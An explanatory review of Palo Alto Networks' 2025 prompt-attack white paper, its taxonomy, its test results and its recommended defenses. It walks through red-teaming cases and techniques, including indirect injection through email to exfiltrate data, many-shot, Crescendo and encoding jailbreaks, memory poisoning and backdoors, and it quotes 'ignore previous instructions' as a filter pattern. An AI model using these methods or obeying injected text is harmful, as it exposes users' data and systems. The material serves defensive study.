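# Palo Alto Networks' 2025 report on prompt attacks and its classification of them

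## The report, the applications it covers and its four kinds of harm

A prompt attack is an input designed to make a large language model (LLM), or an application built on one, do something unintended. An LLM is trained on text and responds to written input. Companies now build LLMs into email assistants, customer-service chatbots and coding tools, so a successful attack can expose private data or trigger actions in other software. In April 2025 the security company Palo Alto Networks published *Securing GenAI* (Oswal, Islam, Hewlett and colleagues, 2025), a 34-page white paper that classifies prompt attacks both by the harm they do and by the technique they use.

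### Publication and authorship

The white paper lists 18 authors. Nine hold research posts, and the others include machine-learning engineers, two product managers and several executives, among them Anand Oswal, the general manager for network security. Oswal (2025) announced the work on the company's blog on 9 April, in *New Frontier of GenAI Threats*. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, published a condensed article that keeps the classification but leaves out the references and the tables of test results. *SoK: PIAtlas*, a survey of prompt injection by Damianakis and Psounis (2026), gives that article the same date and credits it to X. Zou, presumably the Xu Zou among the white paper's authors.

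Palo Alto Networks sells products for the problem the white paper describes. The executive summary introduces one of them, AI Runtime Security, and the advice on each of the four harms names at least one company product. The document also serves as marketing, and TechTarget's *New taxonomy reveals how prompt attacks compromise GenAI systems* (2025) offered it for download in November 2025. This commercial interest matters more for the choice of remedies than for the definitions, which a reader can check against any application.

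### How a request travels through an application

The white paper divides an application into five parts: the application's own code, one or more AI models, datasets, tools, and users, who may be people or other programs. One of its examples is an assistant that uses a company's internal documents to answer employees' questions.

Suppose an employee asks such an assistant whether she can claim a train ticket. The application code converts her question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the vectors of the company's documents to find the closest passages, say three paragraphs of the travel policy. This lookup is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The code then sends the model one text containing the system prompt (the developer's instructions, which the user normally does not see), the paragraphs and the question. If the answer depends on what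 she has already claimed, the model can output the name of a tool, here a query to the expenses database, and the parameters for it. The code runs the query, adds the result to the text and calls the model again for the answer. The developer uses training data earlier, to fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular job).

The employee sees only the first and last steps of this process. Palo Alto Networks therefore argues that a company cannot protect an application by monitoring only user input and final output, and must also inspect what passes between the model and the databases and tools. Its own product does this, but the argument holds regardless, because hostile text in a policy document enters through the database and a filter on the employee's question does not check it.

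### Why instructions and data get mixed up

The model processes the developer's rules, the policy paragraphs and the question as a single sequence of tokens (short pieces of text), with markers labeling each part of the sequence. Developers also train models to give the system prompt more authority than the user, and to treat retrieved text as information only.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much these markers affect a model's internal processing. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, on identical passages under different markers, so that it could learn only the markers' effect. Then they applied it to a conversation about gardening. With the correct markers, the probe gave passages of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% without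 any markers and 85% when the researchers marked the whole conversation as user input, so the style of the text outweighed its markers. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe showed the least confusion of this kind to 70% where it showed the most.

Prompt injection is related to an older software flaw, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them because the application has pasted the field into its query. Developers prevent this with parameterized queries, which set the structure of the query before any user text arrives. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), the same solution does not work for prompt injection. A parser can separate code from data in SQL because SQL has a grammar, but natural language has no such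 grammar, and models learn in training to follow instructions wherever they appear. Developers can still mark off untrusted text with delimiters and warnings, which *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls useful engineering practices that create no hard security boundary.

Attackers exploit this weakness in two ways, which Damianakis and Psounis express in notation. The model's input is a context C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is the data (retrieved documents, web pages, tool results and stored memories). The model should obey s and u and treat d purely as content. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and writes the hostile text into u. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants it in d, and the user may well be the victim. In both cases, the attacker wants the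 text most likely to produce the desired response. Because a model samples its words, the same attack can work on one try and fail on the next.

An indirect attack may need no account or special access, because some applications retrieve pages from the public internet, where anyone can publish. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, a tiny share. They also cite Google's finding that malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

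A jailbreak overlaps with injection, but it targets the model's safety rules, getting the model to produce what they forbid. It can work on a model with no application around it. Injection needs a trusted instruction to override, and it may break only the application's own rules, as when someone gets a shop's chatbot to recommend a competitor. The white paper does not maintain this distinction and uses "prompt attack" for both.

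### The four impact categories

Goal hijacking redirects an application from its intended task to one the attacker has chosen. In the white paper's example, a job applicant hides a request for a favorable assessment in a résumé. The employer's screening tool sends the résumé to a model and tells it to assess the candidate, and the model may follow the hidden request. No safety rule prevents this, because favorable assessments are part of the tool's normal work. Palo Alto Networks separates hijacking from guardrail bypass because the attacker has to change the goal but may not have to break any restriction. The white paper also introduces indirect prompt injection under this heading, which is a little misleading because indirect injection is a way to get text to the model and can lead to any of the four harms.

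Guardrail bypass means getting around a restriction, which can be a rule in the system prompt, a habit of refusal that the model learned in training, or a separate monitor that screens inputs. For example, a shop's chatbot might have a filter that blocks questions about cooking. A customer who wants a pancake recipe writes the request in a simple code. The filter doesn't decode the message, so it finds no forbidden word and lets it through. The model was trained on plenty of encoded text, so it decodes the request and answers.

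One weakness of guardrail bypass as a category of harm is that getting past a guardrail is usually a step toward something else. The pancake recipe, for example, harms nobody. The white paper's list of what a bypass makes possible, from toxic output to the misuse of plugin permissions, partly reflects this. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, separates "enablers", which give an attacker more leverage, from "outcomes", which do the damage, and counts safety bypass as an enabler in some cases. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi, Bray and colleagues, 2026), a later Palo Alto Networks taxonomy that shares an author with the white paper, also draws the line differently. It classes an attack as a safety bypass if it succeeds through harmful output and as hijacking if it requires the model to take an action. Under that rule, the résumé trick would probably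 move from hijacking to safety bypass, because its immediate effect is a few words of output.

In an information leakage attack, the attacker extracts confidential information, often the system prompt. A customer might ask a shopping assistant to repeat its instructions and receive all of them, including the conditions for an unannounced discount. The model can quote the system prompt because it is part of the context the model uses to write its answer. The prompt also helps an attacker plan further attacks, since it describes the guardrails still to be overcome. The white paper's other example is leak replay, in which a prompt draws out sensitive text from the model's training data or earlier sessions. The two need different precautions, because a developer can quickly remove secrets from a system prompt but cannot easily remove memorized text from a trained model.

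Infrastructure attacks damage or exhaust the computing resources behind an application. Some only run up costs. A short request for an enormous amount of repetition can keep the model generating text until it fills its context window or the server times out, and the operator pays for the computing. Remote code execution is far more serious. Some applications run commands that a model has written, so an attacker who can steer the model can choose the commands, such as one that deletes files. This harm depends on the application as much as on the model, because a chatbot that only displays text doesn't execute anything. Damianakis and Psounis list a confirmed flaw in a released product, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, that allowed remote code execution.

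The boundaries of this last category are unclear. The white paper classes as an infrastructure case the experience of a developer who asked ChatGPT in November 2024 for code to connect to the Solana blockchain. ChatGPT's web search had picked up a fraudulent address, which ended up in the code, and the developer lost private keys and cryptocurrency. The attack harmed the developer but did not damage ChatGPT's infrastructure, and "information leakage" would describe the stolen keys at least as well.

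### One attack, several harms

The white paper acknowledges that a single attack can fall into more than one category. Its best example is a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that was revealed in August 2024. Copilot can summarize a user's recent email, so an attacker sends a phishing message containing hidden instructions. When Copilot processes the message, the instructions make it search the user's other emails for sensitive data instead of summarizing, which is indirect goal hijacking. Copilot then encodes the data in a web address on the attacker's server and shows it to the user as a link. If the user clicks the link, the browser sends the data to that server, and the attack also becomes information leakage. Damianakis and Psounis note that EchoLeak, a later flaw in the same product, allowed data theft without a click.

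So the categories work better as labels that an analyst can combine than as mutually exclusive classes. In the Copilot case, the hijacking came first and made the leak possible. If an analyst recorded only the leak, the record would omit the stage at which a defender could have stopped the attack.

### Three weaknesses in agents

An AI agent is an application in which a model plans steps, calls tools and keeps a memory. The white paper gives the example of several agents that together take in sales leads, plan how to approach them, send the emails and handle the replies. It states that many popular agent platforms share three weaknesses, but does not name the platforms or cite a source.

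The first is memory corruption. An attacker gets an instruction into the agent's long-term memory, for example that it should always use one particular service, and the agent keeps following it whatever its user asks for. Unlike an instruction in an ordinary chat, it remains after the chat ends and can affect every later session. The second weakness is the exposure of instructions and tool schemas, which describe the functions an agent can call and the input each accepts. Crafted prompts can make the agent print them. The attacker can then use this information to misuse the tools directly, by having the agent call a function with malicious input. The white paper's example is an SQL injection sent through a booking tool to the database behind it. Using parameterized queries in the booking tool, an established defense against SQL injection, would stop this attack.

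Palo Alto Networks fits all three into its existing categories. Corrupted memory can lead to goal hijacking or guardrail bypass, exposed schemas are leaked information, and misused tools can damage infrastructure. Damianakis and Psounis similarly treat poisoned memories and poisoned tool descriptions as new channels for familiar kinds of attack text.

### The case for sorting by harm

Oswal argues that a classification should put impact first because techniques evolve and most practitioners care more about the broader consequences. The agent weaknesses lend this some support, since they did not require a fifth category. A company deciding what to protect also has good reason to start from what it could lose. But Oswal also states that the taxonomy covers "all known and emerging prompt attacks", and no mapping of known attacks can establish that. The four categories are so broad that nearly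 any attack would fit, which limits the value of such complete coverage.

Techniques also probably change more slowly than the argument requires. Individual tricks come and go, but Damianakis and Psounis classify attacks by how the text is constructed, deliberately leaving out the attacker's goal. They derive six classes from general properties of language models, such as susceptibility to text that imitates a trusted source, and argue that an attacker can change the topic, channel and much of the wording while using the same construction. If they are right, categories of technique at that level could be about as durable as categories of harm. They would also be more useful to anyone building a filter, because a filter has to judge the text before any harm has occurred. Iyer and colleagues later combined the two approaches in a grid of targets against techniques. The white paper had already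 partly done this, with tables that mark which of the four harms each of more than 30 attack methods can cause.

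## The attack techniques and how often they worked in tests

*Securing GenAI* also sorts attacks by the attacker's method. It defines a technique as a general strategy and an approach as one concrete way of carrying it out. It groups the approaches into four families: prompt engineering, social engineering, obfuscation and knowledge poisoning.

### The four families

Prompt engineering attacks exploit the way a model predicts what should come next from everything in its context, including the order, layout and examples. In a few-shot attack, the attacker writes several invented examples of a model complying with forbidden requests and then adds the real request, which the model tends to treat as the next item in the series. A many-shot attack uses a long list of such examples. Payload splitting breaks a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces and gets the model to reassemble them.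 An adversarial suffix is a string, often gibberish to people, found by a computer search that keeps altering the prompt to raise the probability of the reply the attacker wants.

Social engineering originally meant tricking people into breaking security rules, but here it covers attacks that give the model a false reason to comply. Whether a request is acceptable often depends on its context, which the attacker supplies in these attacks. Roleplay and hypothetical scenarios present the request as fiction or theory. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and escalates over a conversation in small steps that refer back to the model's own answers, so no single message needs to name the forbidden topic. In Bad Likert Judge, the attacker asks the model to grade the harmfulness of text on a scale and then write a sample for each grade. The sample for the most harmful grade may contain the material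 the attacker wants.

Obfuscation disguises a request in a form the model can still read, such as an encoding scheme, a language with little training data, or a word drawn in keyboard characters. The pancake recipe in code, described earlier, got past a filter this way. The disguise can also defeat the model's own safety training. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) calls this weakness "mismatched generalization", because the model's general training included plenty of encoded text but its training to refuse requests probably included few encoded ones.

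Knowledge poisoning corrupts the material that a model learns from or looks up. If an application uses retrieval, a few planted texts can be enough to make it give the attacker's chosen answer to a chosen question. A backdoor is a hidden function that an attacker inserts during training. The model behaves normally until a particular input triggers it. The white paper calls the Solana incident "backdoor knowledge poisoning", but this contradicts its own definition, because ChatGPT found the fraudulent address through a web search.

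Knowledge poisoning doesn't fit well with the other families because it describes where an attacker puts the text rather than how the attacker words it. A poisoned document can itself contain roleplay or encoded instructions. The boundaries between other families are also unclear. The white paper puts AutoDAN under prompt engineering and PAIR under social engineering, although both automate the search for a prompt that works.

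### How the approaches map to harms

A table in the white paper lists 35 approaches and marks which of the four harms each can cause. The text then defines 33 of them and repeats their impacts. Of the other two, knowledge poisoning has one row for the whole family, and "output obfuscation" appears in the table without a definition anywhere. A recount of the 33 gives these totals:

| Family | Approaches | Goal hijacking | Guardrail bypass | Information leakage | Infrastructure attack |
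|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt engineering | 14 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Social engineering | 13 | 10 | 13 | 6 | 0 |
| Obfuscation | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 33 | 20 | 27 | 16 | 3 |

Every social engineering and obfuscation approach has the guardrail bypass label, so that label adds no information once a reader knows an attack belongs to either family. Twelve approaches, including some as different as payload splitting, storytelling and reversed text, have exactly the same three harm labels. The labels are most useful for distinguishing the six approaches that don't lead to guardrail bypass, but the harm is already clear from most of their names, such as "prompt leakage" and "remote code execution".

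Some of the labels also look arbitrary. The report marks encoding schemes with three harms and cipher text with one, although both disguise a request and rely on the model to decode it. It marks repeat-instruction attacks, which ask for the same characters many times, only with infrastructure attack, although their definition mentions leaked training data. A mark means only that a harm is possible, so readers can't tell common results from rare ones.

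Real attacks also usually need more than one technique label, as the white paper acknowledges. Damianakis and Psounis later measured this using their own scheme. The median attack template in their curated collection combines two classes and three techniques, and obfuscation appears alone in only 4 of 252 records. Labeling is also error-prone. When Schulhoff and colleagues had GPT-4 sort 1,000 attack prompts by technique, its labels matched theirs about 75% of the time. The table is therefore probably more useful as a checklist of techniques to try against an application than for sorting incidents.

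### The tests

Palo Alto Networks tested eight models with attacks from three public datasets. It identifies the models only by size, from 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to "8X220B", which presumably means eight components of 220 billion parameters each. It reports each result as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that got the model to do what the attacker wanted.

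Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) uses test cases with three parts: a system prompt containing a rule, an input meant to make the model break it, and a yes-or-no question that a second model answers to decide whether the attack worked. Some rules protect a password or private data. Others only keep a chatbot on topic, so breaking them does little damage. The cases cover 15 kinds of attack, and there are 251 of them according to *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024).

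Tensor Trust began as an online game. Each player wrote instructions meant to make a model output "access granted" only in response to a secret code, and other players tried to break in. In *Tensor Trust*, Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) collected more than 126,000 attacks and built two tests from them. One has 569 attacks that try to extract the code, and the other has 775 that try to hijack the model into granting access without it.

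HackAPrompt was a 2023 contest in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts for ten increasingly difficult levels. On most levels, they had to make a model output a fixed phrase and nothing else. The white paper reports results for levels 2 to 9.

| Test | What counts as success | Average over eight models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval | The model breaks a rule in its system prompt | 30% | 16%, 47% |
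| Tensor Trust, extraction | The model reveals the access code | 62% | 15%, 88% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | The model grants access without the code | 38% | 13%, 50% |
| Tensor Trust, overall | Either of the above | 48% | 14%, 66% |
| HackAPrompt | The model outputs the fixed phrase or a secret key | 32% | 17%, 39% |

Model 6, the largest, had the lowest overall attack success rate on all three datasets. Otherwise, size did not predict the rate well. One 8-billion-parameter model had rates of 35% on CyberSecEval and 33% on HackAPrompt, while the other had 20% and 39%. Differences in training probably matter at least as much as size, but readers cannot investigate them because the report does not name the models.

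The CyberSecEval figures agree fairly well with earlier work. Bhatt and colleagues reported success rates between 26% and 41% for the models they tested in 2024. They also found that asking for restricted content in a different format usually worked, while encoding the request rarely did. Palo Alto Networks found the same contrast, with average success rates of 50% and 11%.

### Checking the headline figures

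The white paper presents three "top attack vectors" at the start, the first of which is the many-shot attack, with a success rate "as high as 86%" and an average of 50%. The eight rates behind that average are 86, 57, 14, 43, 86, 29, 43 and 43%, all multiples of one seventh, rounded to the nearest percent. The prompt counts implied by the rates for the other 14 kinds of attack, plus seven many-shot prompts, add up to exactly 251, the size of the dataset. So 86% almost certainly means six prompts out of seven, and the average is 28 successes in 56 attempts. If the seven prompts were a random sample of many-shot attacks, a 95% confidence interval for the 86% would run from about 49% to 97%, which is far too wide to rank many-shot above the alternatives.

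The appendix also reports "consistently" high success for repeated-token attacks, which put long runs of the same characters in the prompt. By the same arithmetic, there were only six of these attacks, and their success rates ranged from 0 to 83%. Some of the 251 cases may be duplicates. Inspect Evals, an evaluation library from the UK's AI Security Institute, removed duplicate prompt-injection records from its version of the test, *CyberSecEval_2*, in January 2026. Its changelog does not give the number removed.

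The second headline result is for information leakage, where attacks succeeded 62% of the time on average and 88% at most. These figures come from the 569 extraction attacks in Tensor Trust, so chance is a much smaller problem, but selection is a bigger one. Toyer and colleagues kept an attack only if it succeeded against at least two of three reference models from 2023: GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Instant 1.2 and PaLM 2. This makes sense for a demanding benchmark, but it means the 62% is the success rate of attacks already known to work, not of attacks in general. If any of the eight anonymous models was one of those three, its rate would be especially inflated.

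The 88% rate is also the highest of the 200 individual rates in the white paper's results, and it was measured on the smallest model. Unit 42 repeats the figure in its condensed article and accurately describes it as a result for certain attacks on certain models. But the white paper's claim of "consistently" high leakage is hard to reconcile with rates of 15% for Model 6 and 41% for Model 8.

HackAPrompt's level 2 offers some separate support for the leakage result. The white paper correctly labels the level as leakage but wrongly describes it as forcing out a predefined phrase, which is the goal of the other levels. According to Schulhoff and colleagues' description of the contest, the model's instructions in level 2 contain a secret key and forbid revealing it, and the attacker has to get the model to output the key with no other text. Attacks on this level succeeded 57% of the time on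 average. Model 1, which had the 88% rate on Tensor Trust, revealed the key in 87% of attempts.

The HackAPrompt rates are difficult to interpret. Of the 41,596 prompts that competitors formally submitted, 83.2% had succeeded, compared with only 7.7% of the 560,161 from the practice area. The white paper does not state which set it used, or whether it selected prompts that had worked before. Its overall average of 32% is higher than the plain average of the eight levels, 27%, so some levels apparently contributed more prompts than others. Many successful entries also relied on quirks of one model, so a low rate on another model may show only that the trick did not transfer. For example, some competitors filled most of a model's context window so that it had room to output only the required phrase.

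The third headline gives goal hijacking an average success rate of 50%, but 38% is the better figure. That was the average for Tensor Trust, one of the two dedicated hijacking tests, and for CyberSecEval's attacks that tell a model to ignore its previous instructions, which the white paper classes as hijacking. In the other dedicated test, HackAPrompt, the averages for the seven hijacking levels ranged from 1% to 45%. The only figure that matches the headline is CyberSecEval's 50% for "output formatting manipulation", which the results table labels "hijacking with cipher text". But the white paper's mapping lists cipher text only under guardrail bypass. The example of this attack in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* asks the model to translate a private detail it is supposed to keep secret, which is information leakage. Because the attack disguises the output, it would fit well in the undefined "output obfuscation"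 row.

The executive summary adds that some techniques succeeded more than 50% of the time "across models of different scales", up to trillion-parameter models. Only Model 6 appears to be that large, and none of its 25 success rates was above 45%. The claim is true if it refers to averages over all eight models, but readers would naturally think that some techniques also worked on the largest model more than half the time.

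The white paper gives no results specifically for infrastructure attacks, although they are one of its four impact categories. CyberSecEval could have provided some, because it includes a separate set of 500 prompts that ask a model to misuse a code interpreter, for example to escape from its isolated environment. Bhatt and colleagues found that models complied with 13% to 47% of these prompts, but the white paper doesn't report a test with them.

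Palo Alto Networks' *Explore the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* (2025), published that November, exaggerates the results further. It cites the prompt attack report as finding that over half of all injection attempts bypassed safety filters, "even in production-grade systems". The overall average success rates on the three datasets were 30%, 48% and 32%, all below half. The tables also list models, not production systems with filters around them.

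### What the rates leave out

The tests give no success rate for many of the approaches in the classification. Bhatt and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that take several messages or use an optimization algorithm, and the other two datasets also test one input at a time. These limits exclude Crescendo, AutoDAN and Deceptive Delight, a multi-message approach that Palo Alto Networks researchers described in 2024. The tests therefore cannot show whether the approaches they cover are the most dangerous.

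The goals in the tests are artificial, too. *Evaluating prompt injection datasets*, from the security company HiddenLayer, criticizes the heavy use of contest data because its attack goals are very narrow and match real attacks poorly. The standard example is getting a model to output HackAPrompt's fixed phrase. Testers can check for an exact phrase with a program, and nobody has to produce harmful content. But a model that outputs the phrase might still refuse to send someone's email to a stranger.

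A low attack success rate can also be misleading if the model refuses many requests. Toyer and colleagues therefore measured whether each model still granted access when it received the correct code. Palo Alto Networks published no equivalent, so Model 6's good results might partly reflect a tendency to reject legitimate requests. A low rate also offers little protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 14% chance of success, Model 6's overall rate on Tensor Trust, the probability of at least one success in five attempts would be 1 − 0.86⁵, or about 53%. Real attempts are not independent, and attackers can learn from their failures.

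The attack success rates are now mainly of historical interest. The datasets date from 2023 and 2024, and the models were available by April 2025. Developers have had years to train newer models on these public prompts, so even a very low rate today could be a result of that training.

Testing has also shifted toward agents and indirect injection. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) tests an agent system with 1,120 base cases, which combine 16 channels through which hostile text can arrive, two ways of carrying it and 35 attacker objectives. The researchers ran each case once with the objective in plain words and once with each of 12 methods of disguising or strengthening it, making 14,560 runs. The plain runs are a baseline for measuring how much each method adds to an attack with the same objective. Palo Alto Networks' tests have no such baseline, so many-shot prompts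 might have succeeded half the time because of their examples, or because those seven prompts happened to have easy goals.

Success rates from such an agent test are not comparable with the white paper's 30% or 62%. In an agent test, the hostile text arrives through a document or tool rather than mostly from the user, and the agent may have to take an action for the attack to count. Success rates also varied widely in Ye and colleagues' experiment with agents, which showed that the choice of attack can matter as much as the model. A fair comparison between a 2025 model and a 2026 model would need the same attacks, tools and definition of success.

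## The recommended defenses and how they have held up

*Securing GenAI* reports attack success rates for models on their own and also recommends defenses for the whole application. Most of these defenses are filters, which inspect text entering or leaving a model and block whatever looks dangerous.

### Recommendations for each kind of harm

To prevent goal hijacking, Palo Alto Networks recommends screening the model's input for prompt attacks. A hijacker often has to tell the model to abandon its original task, and a filter can look for that instruction. In Unit 42's condensed article, Palo Alto Networks also recommends controlling access to the data sources a model uses. Access control works well for a library of travel policies, because the employer can decide who edits it, but it does little for an assistant that reads email or the open web, where outsiders write the text.

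The main advice on guardrail bypass is to keep the input filter up to date, because one left unchanged for a few months can develop serious gaps. The white paper also recommends checking the model's output for harmful or off-topic content. This check doesn't depend on how the attacker worded the request, so a shop could block the pancake recipe even if its input filter had failed to decode the question. For agents, the white paper adds a check for attempts to manipulate long-term memory.

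The report recommends scanning inputs and outputs for sensitive data, such as personal details, health records and intellectual property, to guard against information leakage. For infrastructure attacks, it recommends ordinary application security together with scans for malicious links and malware. It also suggests looking for user messages that name an internal tool, since most customers have no reason to know the names of a booking system's functions. It doesn't explain what ordinary application security should include, although this matters a lot when an application runs model-written code.

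### The arguments behind the filters

Palo Alto Networks argues that fixed patterns cannot catch these attacks. A traditional filter might search for the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but an attacker can express the same idea in many other ways. The company therefore recommends filters that use language processing to judge what a text is meant to do. This is a good argument against relying on a list of forbidden phrases, but these filters also misclassify some text, and fixed rules still work well for some jobs, such as allowing links only to approved websites.

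Palo Alto Networks also argues in the white paper that a company must inspect traffic between all the parts of an application. This is hard to reconcile with its advice that developers look for memory manipulation and references to internal tools in the user's input. A web page or an email can contain the same instructions, and a check on the user's messages would miss them.

### Where the defenses could stop the Copilot attack

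The Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerability from August 2024 is a useful test of these recommendations because the attack had several stages. The white paper's own remedy is to scan the text for links and check whether they lead to an attacker's domain. The table lists other points in the attack where a defense could have worked.

| Stage of the attack | Possible defense | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
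| An email with hidden instructions reaches Copilot | Screen the email for prompt attacks | New wording may get past the filter |
| Copilot searches the user's other emails | Give a summarizing task access only to the emails it has to summarize | The assistant becomes less useful |
| Copilot puts private data into a link | Scan the output for sensitive data | Encoding can hide the data from the scanner |
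| Copilot shows the link to the user | Block links to attackers' domains, or to any domain without approval | A list of known bad domains misses new ones |
| The user clicks | Teach users to be careful with links | The user may not realize that the link contains private data |

Two of these defenses, limiting Copilot's access to other emails and allowing links only to approved domains, do not depend on detecting anything suspicious. The white paper mentions neither in its discussion of the case. Teaching users is the weakest defense and offers no protection against EchoLeak, which needed no click. Microsoft patched that flaw in May 2025, according to *OWASP LLM top 10*, a guide to LLM application risks by the security company Wiz.

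In November 2024, ChatGPT gave a developer code that connected to a fraudulent web address instead of a genuine Solana service. For this case, the white paper recommends scanning generated code for malicious links and malware. This would work if the address was already in the scanner's records or could be flagged as suspicious. A filter for prompt attacks might have missed it, because a false address can cause harm without any instruction to the model. The developer could also have limited the loss by testing the code with a wallet that held very little money.

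Similar scams have continued. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found, one of which impersonated a cryptocurrency service. The attackers first raised their sites' search rankings so agents would be more likely to find them.

The white paper publishes no detection or false-alarm rates for any of the Palo Alto Networks products it recommends. Its tests on models don't measure how much a filter would reduce the success of attacks, so a buyer can't use them to judge the products.

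### What filters caught in later tests

Both rates matter because a filter can catch every attack by blocking everything. In *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, by the consultancy Wavestone, Guardrails AI and NeMo Guardrails marked every test prompt as malicious, while LLM Guard marked every one as harmless. The filters from three cloud providers did much better, scoring above 80% on a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

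Palo Alto Networks has measured both rates for other companies' filters. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the built-in filters of three major, unnamed AI platforms. The researchers finished testing before 10 March 2025, a month before the white paper came out. They put the same model behind each set of filters, turned every filter to its strictest setting, and sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 malicious ones. The last column below applies each platform's false-alarm rate to an imaginary service that receives 100,000 prompts, 100 of them attacks.

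| Platform | Malicious prompts blocked on input, of 123 | Harmless prompts blocked on input, of 1,000 | Harmless prompts blocked per 100,000 received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 1 | about 100 |
| 2 | 112 | 6 | about 600 |
| 3 | 114 | 131 | about 13,100 |

On this imaginary service, Platform 3 would catch about two more attacks than Platform 2 and block 12,500 more harmless prompts. The number of false alarms would also depend on what users ask. Of Platform 3's 131 false alarms, 95 were for mathematics questions, and all seven on the other two platforms were for requests to review code. A programming company would therefore probably have a higher rate of false alarms than these averages.

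The study also supports the argument against fixed patterns. Unit 42 sorted 71 of the malicious prompts that got past the input filters, and 59 of them used role-play. The researchers suspect that the filters relied on keywords or explicit phrases, which a fictional setting allows an attacker to avoid. (They sorted 51 misses for Platform 1, although the 65 prompts it blocked imply 58.)

With the input filters switched off, the model refused 109 of the 123 malicious prompts. The output filters on the three platforms then stopped 9, 13 and 8 of the remaining 14. The model's safety training therefore stopped most of the malicious prompts in this test, but it would probably help less against goal hijacking that breaks no safety rule, such as the résumé trick.

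The malicious prompts are also a narrow sample. Unit 42 took them from a public collection of jailbreaks and chose only those that had succeeded before. Each prompt sought forbidden content in a single message, so the results are weak evidence of whether the same filters would detect an email containing an instruction to search someone's mailbox. The attackers in this test also did not revise their prompts after a filter blocked them. Wiz reports that, in rigorous benchmark tests, filters alone did not stop attackers who adapted to them.

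### Nine attacks on an investment assistant

In May 2025, Jay Chen and Royce Lu, who also co-wrote the white paper, published *AI Agents Are Here. So Are the Threats* for Unit 42. They built an investment assistant from three cooperating agents: one dealt with the customer, one read financial news and one managed the customer's shares. They built a version in each of two open-source frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and carried out nine kinds of attack on both. They concluded that most of the weaknesses came from insecure design, poor configuration and unsafe tools, and did not depend on the framework.

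Unit 42 lists content filtering as a defense for eight of the nine attacks. The exception is an attack in which a customer requests someone else's transaction by its number. The request looks normal, so a filter has nothing to detect. The tool returns the record because it never checks whether the customer is allowed to see it. The solution is to add that check, and Unit 42 recommends scanning tools for such flaws.

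For other attacks, the study supplies the ordinary security advice that the white paper left vague. It recommends running an agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with little access to files and networks. In one attack, the researchers used the code tool to steal an access token from the cloud service that hosted the assistant. Blocking the tool's connection to that internal service would prevent this theft even if the attacker fully controlled the model.

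Another attack resembles the Copilot case but needs no click. Instructions on a compromised web page direct the news agent to open an address on the attacker's server, with the customer's conversation history included in the address. Unit 42 recommends only stricter system prompts and content filtering against this attack. Its advice to let the code tool connect only to necessary domains would also make sense for the tool that reads web pages. The instructions naming that tool are on the page, so a check on the user's messages would miss them.

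The study shows that these attacks are possible, but it doesn't measure how much each defense reduces their success. Its conclusion that no single defense is enough is still well supported, because the transaction attack gets past filters, and other attacks depend on different flaws.

### Injection on live websites

In March 2026, Unit 42 reported 22 techniques that attackers had used for indirect injection on live websites and described 12 cases. Some pages contained instructions for agents to send money or delete a database. A scam advertisement for "military glasses", reported in December 2025, contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled an ad-checking system in actual use, so the report documents attempts but doesn't show how often they work.

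Most of the attempts were fairly simple. Social engineering, such as a false claim of authority, made up 85.2% of the methods for getting past a model's safeguards, and 37.8% of the injections were in plain, visible text. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make the model produce irrelevant output, while 14.2% sought to destroy data. Filters should be able to stop many such attacks. But Unit 42 could count only the injections its systems detected, so the figures probably underrepresent attackers who were good at avoiding detection.

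Besides safety training and markers for untrusted text, Unit 42 recommends "design-level defenses". This goes further than the white paper, which mostly recommends better detection.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Detection tries to stop a model from being deceived. The alternative is to restrict the damage a deceived model can do. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Mayur Sewani, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, explains that the impact of an injection grows with the AI's privileges, and that a browser assistant that can only summarize is low-risk. Copilot's task was also only to summarize, but it could search the mailbox and display links, which was enough to leak data.

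OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance, adopted this approach in its 2026 Top 10 for LLM Applications. In the announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), the list's founder, Steve Wilson, called for "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and for enforceable controls on what it can access, decide and do. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security firm Citadelo, OWASP sees no reliable way to prevent prompt injection. Developers should keep their filters but treat them as less important than limiting the consequences of an attack. Palo Alto Networks contributed to the 2026 list, and Jaimin Patel, one of the white paper's authors, praised it in the announcement.

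The simplest control is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. In Citadelo's example, a tool that summarizes email should be able to read messages but not send them. It should also run with the user's permissions, so that it cannot read anyone else's mail. These limits would not have stopped the Copilot attack, because Copilot read only messages the victim was allowed to see and never had to send an email. A developer would have to limit access for each task and treat every link as a possible data leak.

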